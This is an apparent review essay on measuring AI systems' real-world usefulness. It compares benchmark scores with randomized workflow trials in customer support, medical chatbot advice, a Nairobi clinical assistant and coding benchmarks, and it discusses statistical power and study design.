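An A/B test also assigns people by chance, so its comparison can be just as sound. Its usual weakness is that it measures only what the product logs. Russell and Gillespie (2016), in *Measuring the behavioral impact of machine translation quality improvements with A/B testing*, tested translations on Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. The site's general-purpose translator translated "clutch" as the car part, although on Etsy the word almost always means a purse. The researchers trained custom English-to-French systems on the site's own listings and tested one of them for 66 days on 88,106 visitors. The site randomly assigned each visitor to the old translator or the new one. The custom translations raised the share of visits with a purchase by a relative 8.7% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 14.8%), for example from 2.00% to 2.17%.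 Etsy did not publish the actual rates, so outsiders cannot work out how much the improvement was worth.

Of three custom systems, Russell and Gillespie tested the one with the lowest BLEU score (46.9, against 48.2 and 50.4). They chose it because it was the only one that bilingual raters significantly preferred to the general translator, which scored 38.3. Both BLEU and the A/B test favored the custom system over the general one, but choosing by BLEU score would have led to a different custom system. The other two never ran on the site, so we don't know whether they would have led to more or fewer sales.

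Companies now use the same design for systems that talk to customers directly. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports an A/B test of an automated support agent in which experts found a consultation error in 9.3% of the interactions they checked, compared with 25.9% in the control group.

A before-and-after study, such as Moramarco's seven-month study of consultation notes, compares people's work with the model to their own earlier work without it. This design is often cheap to run, because an organisation may already have the records it needs. But the apparent effect of the model also includes the effect of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as the workload or the staff's experience. A customer support study described below shows how badly this can mislead.

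An observational study measures only people who use the system, with nothing to compare them against. It can be the only option when nobody did the task before. Reiter's example is a system by Nygaard and colleagues (2024) that alerts credit officers to news about companies that have borrowed money. A manual check of 3,500 alerts found that 23% contained new information. That is useful to know, but it does not show whether the officers made better lending decisions, or how soon they would have heard the news anyway.

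Monitoring a product after launch is also observational. The support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* had an automation rate of 80.8% in its A/B test and weekly averages of 84.4% to 87.8% after launch. The agent may have improved, or customers may have asked easier questions, but the figures cannot show which without a control group.

### Randomizing by person, team or task

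Researchers also have to decide what to randomize. The simplest choice is people, either the workers who use a system or the customers who encounter it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which randomly gave some of its customer service agents access to an assistant built in 2023. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested solutions, which the agents could use, change or ignore.

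Because agents could ignore the assistant, the researchers estimated two effects. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average outcomes between everyone who had access and everyone who did not. The local average treatment effect is the effect of using the assistant, for people who use it when they have access. In the simplest case, it is the first effect divided by the share of chats in which access led to use. If access shortens the average chat by six seconds and agents use the assistant in 30% of chats, using it shortens those chats by an average of 20 seconds. This assumes that access makes no difference to the other 70%. The assumption is less certain at Alibaba, where agents handle several chats at once and help with one could affect the rest.

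The assistant made service faster and raised customers' ratings, but it had no significant effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Whether a company saw a benefit would therefore have depended on which measure it tracked. Although average ratings rose, they fell among the fifth of agents who had the highest ratings before the trial, and those agents' repeat contacts increased.

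Retailers more often randomize consumers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports seven experiments at an online retailer, six of which randomized consumers. The seventh tested titles for Google advertisements and randomized products instead, presumably because the retailer could not control which version each person saw on Google.

Randomizing individual workers can understate an assistant's effect when colleagues help one another. If half of a team has the assistant and passes on its answers, the other half improves too. Randomizing whole teams avoids most of this problem but leaves far fewer independent units to compare. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a laboratory study of creative decisions, recruited 450 students but had only 30 teams of three in each of its five conditions. This gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, which is a large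 effect. With 90 students working independently in each condition, it could have detected a difference of about 0.42. Randomizing teams is harder in real workplaces. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) says that randomizing teams or offices takes extraordinary logistical effort and that the firms willing to make it tend to be large, so researchers learn little about small workplaces.

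The third option is to randomize tasks, so that the same person does some with the system and some without it. Differences between people then largely cancel out, so a study needs fewer participants. The research group METR used this design in its trials with software developers, which a later section covers. The risk is that one task affects another. A worker who learns a trick from the system on Monday may use it on an unassisted task on Tuesday, which would make the system look less useful than it is.

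### Help in the moment and lasting skill

The size of an effect also depends on what "without the system" means. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, make this explicit in a formula. They describe a person's capability as a list of K indicators, such as the quality of decisions or how much the person remembers later:

C(u, G, D, t) = (I₁, I₂, …, I_K)

Here u is the person, G the goal, D the setting and t the time. The utility of a system y is the difference it makes to that list:

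U(u, G, y, D, t) = C_after(u, G, y, D, t) − C_before(u, G, D, t)

C_before can be the person's level before ever using the system or, despite the name, their level without the system at time t. The first baseline is for measuring lasting change, and the second is for measuring help in the moment.

Suppose a trainee resolves 10 cases a day in January, before getting an assistant. In June the trainee resolves 14 a day with the assistant and 9 without it. The assistant adds five cases a day in June, but the trainee's own skill has dropped by one case a day since January. A manager who compared only January's work with June's assisted work would see a gain of four and miss the loss of skill. Measuring a change in skill requires the trainee to work unassisted in June too, which is why Mondal and Bhardwaj call for tests of unassisted performance after people have used a system.

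The formula still needs a control group. Most trainees improve in five months, so this trainee's January level is a poor guide to what they would have achieved without the assistant. If similar trainees who never had it went from 10 cases a day to 12, the loss of skill due to the assistant was three cases a day rather than one.

Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, measured performance both with and without AI. They had 1,174 adults do a business problem-solving task online, some with an AI assistant and some without, followed by a module without AI. They conclude that the assistant narrowed the gap between more and less educated people during the task, but that underlying skill differences still shaped what people could do unassisted. Without the second module, the experiment would have captured only the narrower gap.

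### How large a study has to be

Small effects take a lot of data to detect. Suppose that a company's agents resolve 60% of conversations and it wants to know whether an assistant raises this to 63%. The starting point is realistic: in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), another field experiment at Alibaba, average resolution rates in the groups of workers were 59% to 61%. The standard formula for the number of conversations in each arm (the group with the assistant and the group without) is:

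n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.63, the result is about 4,100 conversations per arm.

That figure assumes that every conversation is independent. In practice some agents are better than others, so 40 conversations by one agent contain less information than 40 by different agents. The intra-agent correlation expresses how alike one agent's results are, from 0 (no more alike than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). If the company randomizes agents, each handles 40 conversations and the correlation is 0.05, it has to multiply the sample by:

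1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95

The trial now needs about 12,000 conversations per arm, from just over 300 agents. Running it for longer would reduce the number of agents needed, but even with unlimited conversations per agent, the company would need about 200 agents in each arm. A firm with 50 support staff therefore could not reliably detect this improvement by randomizing its staff. Randomizing conversations instead would bring the requirement back to about 4,100 conversations per arm, but agents might then use what they learn from the assistant in conversations where they don't have it.

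Differences in rare outcomes are even harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between quit rates of 3.5% and 4.4%, the smoking trial would have needed about 7,300 people per group, more than eight times as many as it had.

On a benchmark, the equivalent uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. A model that scores 60% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.5 points. This is the typical distance between its score and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. If a second model scored 63% on a different 1,000 questions, the three-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could explain it.

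But a broad benchmark gives both models the same items. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.0 percentage point. Adding another thousand items is usually easy, whereas researchers running a workflow study have to wait for another thousand customers and cannot give the same conversation to both groups. A small standard error means that the score is precise for items of that kind, but it doesn't show that a better score would lead to more resolved cases.

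### An email system with good scores and no clear saving

Braun (2026), in *Solving the Task but Not the Problem*, evaluated one system both ways. A company that arranges energy contracts for consumers was receiving up to 1,200 customer emails a day and wanted to answer them faster. Its new email program sorted messages by topic and urgency, found the customer's details in the company's database and suggested a reply template. The technology was simple even for its time. A basic statistical classifier used the words in each email to sort it, and hand-written rules extracted details such as order numbers. The program did not use a large language model, so the study is evidence about evaluation rather than about current systems.

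Braun reports an accuracy of 0.90 for topics and 0.85 for urgency. He seems to have computed these one category at a time, so if the software failed to recognise that a complaint was about a bonus, it still got credit for not calling it a cancellation. His results for the separate categories imply that the software gave 195 of the 259 test emails, or 75%, the right topic, and 79% of emails in the urgency test the right level. Labelling every email "other" would have got 57% of the topics right, so the software was useful, but less accurate than the reported figures suggest.

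The company introduced the new program without the language features and gave staff eight weeks to get used to it. Braun then measured three ten-day periods, switching the features on only for the middle one. He had added the last period after noticing that the workload had risen.

| Period | Language features | Emails opened per day | Average handling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Off | 486 | 3 min 19 s |
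| Test | On | 546 | 2 min 39 s |
| After | Off | 677 | 2 min 25 s |

Braun found no clear evidence that the features had saved any time. Handling time was 20% lower in the test period, but he kept measuring afterwards, and staff became faster still when the features were off again. Handling times also fell as the workload rose.

The study neither confirms nor rules out a modest time saving. If handling time had been falling steadily from the first period to the last, it would have been about 2 minutes 52 seconds in the middle period, 13 seconds more than Braun measured. But two data points are far too few to establish such a trend, especially as individual employees' times varied a lot.

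The urgency labels changed the order in which staff answered emails. The average wait for a first reply to an urgent email fell from 293 minutes to 260, but for low-priority emails it rose from 300 to 491. In a survey of the 19 employees, 59% preferred the new program with the features, 11% preferred it without them, and the rest wanted the old program back.

Braun argues that the software did its tasks well but the tasks did not matter enough to the job. More than half of the emails fell into the "other" category, where a topic label helps little, and 54% of replies used no template at all. Even so, he would have expected a gain on the remaining emails. He argues that accuracy does not measure how much a task contributes to the whole process, but acknowledges that the company knew about the large "other" category when it designed the system.

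Similar features have saved time elsewhere. *COTA* (2018) describes a system that suggested problem categories and reply templates to support staff. In a trial that randomized thousands of agents, it cut handling time by about 10% with no loss of customer satisfaction. Braun's study could easily have missed a saving of that size. It would have been about 20 seconds per email at Braun's company, where handling time changed by 54 seconds between the two periods without the features.

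### The case for workflow studies

The simplest argument for workflow studies is that they measure what an organisation wants to improve. Benchmark scores are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Few outcome measures are the goal itself, so Reiter goes too far in arguing that impact evaluations avoid this problem by measuring the goal directly. Support agents can reduce handling time by giving curt answers, and at Alibaba ratings rose while repeat contacts did not fall. Still, minutes per email are much closer to what a support manager cares about than a classifier's accuracy is.

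Some buyers also insist on this kind of evidence. A person who assesses AI for part of Britain's National Health Service told Reiter that the lack of proper effectiveness studies, ideally randomized trials, is a major barrier to using such systems there.

Field experiments are realistic, but researchers often see only the finished work and not how the person and the model produced it, as Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluations at Work*. Laboratory studies reveal more of the process but are less like real work. Detailed records can help show the process in the field. Ni and colleagues found from Alibaba's chat logs that when the best agents used the assistant, they spent more time away from the current chat and replied more slowly, which may explain their lower ratings.

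Mondal and Bhardwaj make a broader case. They collected 28 examples from education, software, health care and law in which a system did well by some convenient measure but, in their view, failed at what mattered. They identify three types of failure:

- **Proxy displacement** is treating an easy measure as if it were the real goal. One American health care algorithm predicted patients' costs and used them to stand for medical need. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.
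- **Temporal collapse** is mistaking a short-term or assisted result for a lasting one. Mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but reviews found only weak and inconsistent evidence of benefit at longer follow-up.
- **Distributional concealment** is an average that hides harm to some groups. Personalised learning software may raise the average test score while helping weaker students much less than stronger ones.

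Mondal and Bhardwaj agree that better benchmarks would help in these examples, but argue that a harder benchmark would not make cost a measure of medical need, and that a static test cannot track how a person's skills change over time. To the objection that workflow studies are too expensive, they reply that the expense should be compared with the harm the studies prevent. This argument is persuasive for a sepsis alarm, but much less so for a tool that drafts meeting invitations.

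The paper is about generative AI, but at least ten of its 28 examples concern other technology, including the COMPAS score for predicting reoffending, the Epic model for detecting sepsis, a tenant-screening score and heart-monitor alarms. These can illustrate a general problem with measurement, but they are weak evidence about language models. Some of the 28 examples are predictions rather than observed failures. For instance, the claim that AI summaries harm long-term memory is based on 2006 and 2011 experiments about studying.

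Researchers found several other examples by inspecting a system's output more closely. About 40% of one coding assistant's completions had security flaws, and a third of one legal research tool's answers contained false or unsupported statements. These are intrinsic evaluations that a benchmark could include. The argument for workflow studies rests more on cases where the output looks fine but the person using it does no better, or gets worse at working alone.

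Mondal and Bhardwaj also describe the gap between benchmarks and usefulness as systematic, but their method cannot establish that. They chose examples in which something had gone wrong, so their collection would look the same whether such failures affected 5% or 80% of high-scoring systems. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to select systems before knowing how they turned out and count the successes too.

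Published trials cannot fill this gap, because they may be selected in the opposite direction, toward successes. When Reiter and colleagues reported the smoking trial, they suspected that researchers in their field were choosing not to publish negative results. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose that organisations register their evaluation plans before deploying a system and report the outcomes to a shared database. If enough organisations did so, including those whose systems worked, researchers could calculate how often a good benchmark score is followed by a real benefit.

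## Do high scores carry over when people use the model?

On a benchmark, the model gets the whole question and its answer goes straight to a marking program. People who use a model choose what to tell it and what to do with its reply, so they may leave out information it needs or fail to use a correct answer. Studies that test the same model with and without a person have found that results with a person are much worse in some settings and better in others.

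### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine that they were the patient. Participants chose the health service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

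The three doctors agreed on the right service for each scenario. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. An answer to the second question counted as correct if it included at least one condition from their list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant did up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and questions directly to the models.

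| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The models averaged 94.9% alone and about 69% in conversation, a drop of 26 points. The final answers scored at least another 34 points lower. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation, but the margins of error are about six points either way, so chance could explain the change in ranking.

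The loss was smaller for the choice of service, partly because the models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time. Participants who used them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have. But the groups did not differ significantly in choosing a service. Participants overall chose the right one 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In their public summary, Bean and colleagues tell readers that they are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions but not for choosing a service, which matters more for the care a patient receives.

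People who used GPT-4o were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, even though using it had not measurably helped them. People also liked the personalised smoking letters, which had not measurably helped them either.

### Where the right answers went

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

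Two GPT-4o users were given the scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers give this as an example of inconsistency, but only the user who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, a typical sign of such a bleed. A doctor would have asked the other user about this. The advice to lie down was still a serious error, because the symptoms both users mentioned were alarming enough on their own.

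Some of the model's mistakes were unrelated to what the participant left out. In one conversation, the model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

Participants also had trouble recognising good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Part of the drop in the last step comes from the scoring. A model got credit if any condition it mentioned was relevant, and participants listed fewer conditions, so they had fewer chances to be right.

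The models' scores on MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, were largely uncorrelated with these results. The researchers took 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and compared each model's score with its users' results on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

This is evidence that exam scores don't predict how well the public does with a model's advice, but it is weaker than it looks. Some scenarios had very few matching questions (six for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage), which makes their scores so noisy that they would correlate poorly with anything. With only three models, the comparison mainly tests whether exam scores predict which scenarios people find hard, rather than whether people do better with a higher-scoring model.

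### How far the trial applies to newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now obsolete. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out imagined symptoms. Someone with a real headache can check whether their neck is stiff when answering the chatbot's questions, and would probably try harder, but might be frightened or confused. The scenarios covered common conditions, which people may already know how to look up, so chatbots might compare better with search engines on rarer ones.

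In August 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) still cited this trial as its evidence on use by patients. The paper argues that evaluations start too late, after someone has turned the patient's worries into a clear medical question. Doctors do this by taking a history. In a classic study it cites, the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and history alone matched the accepted diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. The 2026 paper therefore tested whether newer models ask the key questions first and correct a patient's unsafe plans, but the tests did not involve real patients.

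OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test with 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), it also recommended unnecessarily urgent care in 64.8% of the cases that patients could have treated at home.

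These results cannot show whether the gap between the model and its users has narrowed, because no users took part. They do suggest that incomplete messages from patients are not the only problem. But a fixed written case is an imperfect test of a chatbot, because in normal use a chatbot can ask questions before it gives advice. *CARE-Bench* points out that the best reply to a vague message about symptoms may be a few targeted questions and a brief safety warning.

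Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage for now. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he says the real test will be how such tools perform in actual triage. His advice is reasonable for people who can easily reach a doctor. The trial gives people who would otherwise search the web less reason to avoid chatbots, since the control group chose the right service no more often than the chatbot users did.

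### Exam questions turned into conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared models alone with people using models on the same questions. It took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, the collection of exam questions that HELM also uses. People recruited online answered some questions without help and others with a chatbot. When they had the chatbot, they had to send it at least one message but could write whatever they liked. Participants earned $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer. The main study had 650 participants and used GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

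The gap between the models' accuracy alone and the accuracy of people using them depended heavily on how the researchers tested the models alone. When the models had to answer with a single letter, as in HELM, the gap averaged 21 percentage points. When the models answered freely and the researchers then extracted the chosen option, it fell to 10 points. About half of the gap therefore came from the test format, and benchmark designers could remove that half without recruiting participants.

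The remaining differences went in both directions. People using GPT-4o were less accurate than GPT-4o alone on 57% of the questions and more accurate on 15%. With Llama, they were less accurate than the model on 39% and more accurate on 44%. Some questions had only five answers from users, so chance explains some of these differences. Still, people improved on Llama more often, plausibly because it was the weaker model and made more mistakes for them to catch.

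The choice of model also mattered less when people used the models. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, by nine when people went straight to the chatbot, and by five when people first tried to answer the question themselves. A company deciding whether to pay for the stronger model would overestimate the benefit if it looked only at how the models scored alone.

In *ChatBench*, participants who first answered alone later corrected 54% of their wrong answers with the chatbot's help, and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. This is a much better result than in the medical trial, but the comparison was also easier. Bean's control group could search the web, whereas the *ChatBench* participants who answered alone were supposed to have no outside help. Those using the chatbot could also copy the complete question into the chat.

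A benchmark assumes that the user passes on the question more or less word for word, gets an answer and submits it. Participants did this in only 34% of conversations. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o, when tested alone, had answered correctly 50 times out of 50. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. Often the participant had asked a related question that left out something essential. Most of this loss therefore happened before the model answered, whereas in the medical trial more of it happened afterwards. The percentages are approximate because another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations.

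People using a model could also do better than the model did alone on a benchmark. The researchers examined conversations in which a participant using a model correctly answered a question that the model almost never got right alone. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the participant the right answer, so the way the participant asked probably helped. In others, the participant rejected the model's mistake.

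### Simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the participants with language models. Bean and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total. These simulated patients did much better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right service 57.3% of the time.

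The simulated patients were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or none did. Their results only weakly predicted which service people would choose, and did not predict which scenarios people would name conditions for. A developer relying on them would have been too optimistic and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

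Chang and colleagues' own simulator, also based on GPT-4o, similarly overestimated real users' accuracy. To correct this, they trained it on real conversations about 60% of the *ChatBench* questions and tested it on the rest. The correlation between simulated and real users' accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.63 when GPT-4o was the assistant, and from 0.39 to 0.65 when Llama was.

Those are clear improvements over the untrained simulator, but a simpler method did almost as well for Llama. When Llama answered freely on its own, its accuracy had a correlation of 0.61 with its users' accuracy. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.49, so simulation added more. The test questions also came from the same subjects as the training questions, and the users came from the same study. A simulator for patients would need conversations with patients, which developers hope to avoid collecting.

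### The effect of the chatbot itself

In both studies, participants used chat pages that the researchers had set up. Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT add hidden instructions, memory, web search and other features, which can change the answers even if the user types a benchmark question word for word.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured this effect without human users. Benchmarks normally access a model through its API (application programming interface), which is meant for other programs. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent the same prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot's website. They started a new chat each time and switched off memory.

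Averaged over nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 points lower on the websites than through the API. Results were also slightly less consistent on the websites. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API. Some differences were much larger. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on the website on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. Another test presents a personal conflict twice, with the moral roles reversed the second time, and checks whether the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 28.4 points more often on the website.

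API and website rankings matched closely only when the systems' scores were far apart. On a test of factual knowledge where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96. On MMLU, where all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11. When leaderboard scores are close together, a small lead is therefore very weak evidence that a chatbot will answer better.

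Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour by adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions to their API requests. This made the answers about as inconsistent as those on the websites, but it did not close the accuracy gap. Companies don't disclose which version of a model runs on a website, so part of the gap could come from differences between the models.

Most people's chatbots also have some information about them. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 800 people, half of them ChatGPT users and half Gemini users, to paste 13 prepared prompts into their own accounts. Everyone used the same words, so phrasing could not explain any differences in the answers. Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, such as restaurants or companies. The recommended companies included Tesla 93% of the time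 through the API, but only 35% of the time in people's own accounts.

More varied recommendations may be what personalization is meant to produce, so they are not necessarily worse. The other four prompts were benchmark questions, and answers to the two medical ones also varied more in people's accounts. But the researchers deliberately chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so the result cannot show how much personalization changes a typical benchmark score. The comparison also does not separate the effect of personal accounts from that of the websites in general.

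To get closer to a typical score, researchers gave models the profiles or chat histories of ten simulated users and ran 514 MMLU questions for each user. The scores varied by an amount similar to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on the HELM Lite leaderboard. Changes of a few points can reorder a ranking, but they are small next to the 60 points lost in the medical trial. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but what people tell a model and what they do with its answer probably matter much more than the channel they use to ask the question.

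### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

The most encouraging evidence comes from a system whose users don't have to ask it anything. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its software, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review an officer's notes during a visit and point out possible mistakes. The model therefore receives whatever the officer has recorded, and a trained person judges its advice.

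*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much work it took to get officers to use the model's advice. In the first version, officers had to click a button to ask for feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The second version runs automatically whenever an officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell marks feedback the officer can choose to open, and a red alert marks feedback the officer must read before continuing.

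Penda first tried running the checks only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the treatment, and it was awkward to take it back. Early versions also had no green tick, so officers sat waiting in case an alert appeared. Staff who watched the system in use found that it slowed down when many officers used it at once, and engineers cut the average response to under three seconds. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because it judged that slower reasoning models, though better on hard medical questions, would give their advice too late.

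From the end of January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and 108 doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main part of the study, from March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Clinicians with the tool also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history.

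These effects are large for a tool that leaves every decision to the clinician, but the doctors judged written records, not patients. The tool prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes had about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the apparent improvement, especially in history-taking, may be better recording of the same care. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a record contained an error (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

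When GPT-4.1 graded the records instead, it found a 21.5% drop in treatment errors, compared with the doctors' 13%. Korom and colleagues suggest that when a language model checks clinicians' notes, the clinicians may learn to write notes that language models rate highly. Benchmarks that use models as judges, such as MedHELM, could have the same weakness. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the reviewing doctors, which is another reason to want an independent trial.

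In the first month, clinicians with access to the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as the control group, for whom the software ran without showing anything. Penda then had respected colleagues promote the tool, coached individual clinicians and told them how they compared with others. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with access, while it stayed at 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. It is unclear how much the coaching contributed, because Penda was still fixing the software in the first month and the confidence intervals overlap.

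The extra care made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Eight days later, 3.8% of the tool group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached only about 40% of patients for follow-up. Whether patients looked for care elsewhere was also a doubtful guide to the quality of their care, since 7.9% of those who had received inappropriate medicines did so, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones.

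### The later trial

A second trial, published in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, made patients' health its main outcome. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in running or analysing the trial. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

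Neither the raw nor the adjusted result is good evidence that the tool affected treatment failure. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% in the control group (94 of 4,654). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction because the groups had very different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the tool group and only 401 in the control group.

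The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. Detecting modest differences in rarer events such as deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

The quality of the records did improve again. An independent panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they agreed with the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) puts this result in its headline. But the trial found no significant improvement in several decisions, including antibiotic use for fever and diagnosis of high blood pressure. The median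 visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the earlier increase in time did not recur.

The panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. Unlike in the first study, they had no special incentives to use the tool. Agweyu and colleagues also note that officers who share a clinic may pass on what they learn, and that Penda's care was already fairly good. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so some officers in the control group may have used the tool before. All of these factors would make a real benefit harder to detect.

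A 14-day follow-up could also miss some of the benefit. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and says she would have missed what it meant without AI Consult. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but if she had sent the child home and nothing had gone wrong for two weeks, the trial might have recorded the visit as a success.

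## Is code that passes the tests code that a project would accept?

Software development is well suited to comparing benchmark scores with real decisions, because many projects keep public records of which code they accepted. Anyone can propose a change to such a project by submitting a pull request. The project's maintainers, the developers responsible for it, then either merge the change into the project or ask for improvements. Coding benchmarks usually replace the maintainers' review with automatic tests.

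### How SWE-bench Verified scores a model

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that the project has since resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and edits the code without access to the tests used to check the edit.

The tests come from the pull request that originally resolved the issue. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the model has fixed the problem. Others already pass and should keep passing, which checks that the edit has not broken anything else. The model solves a task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

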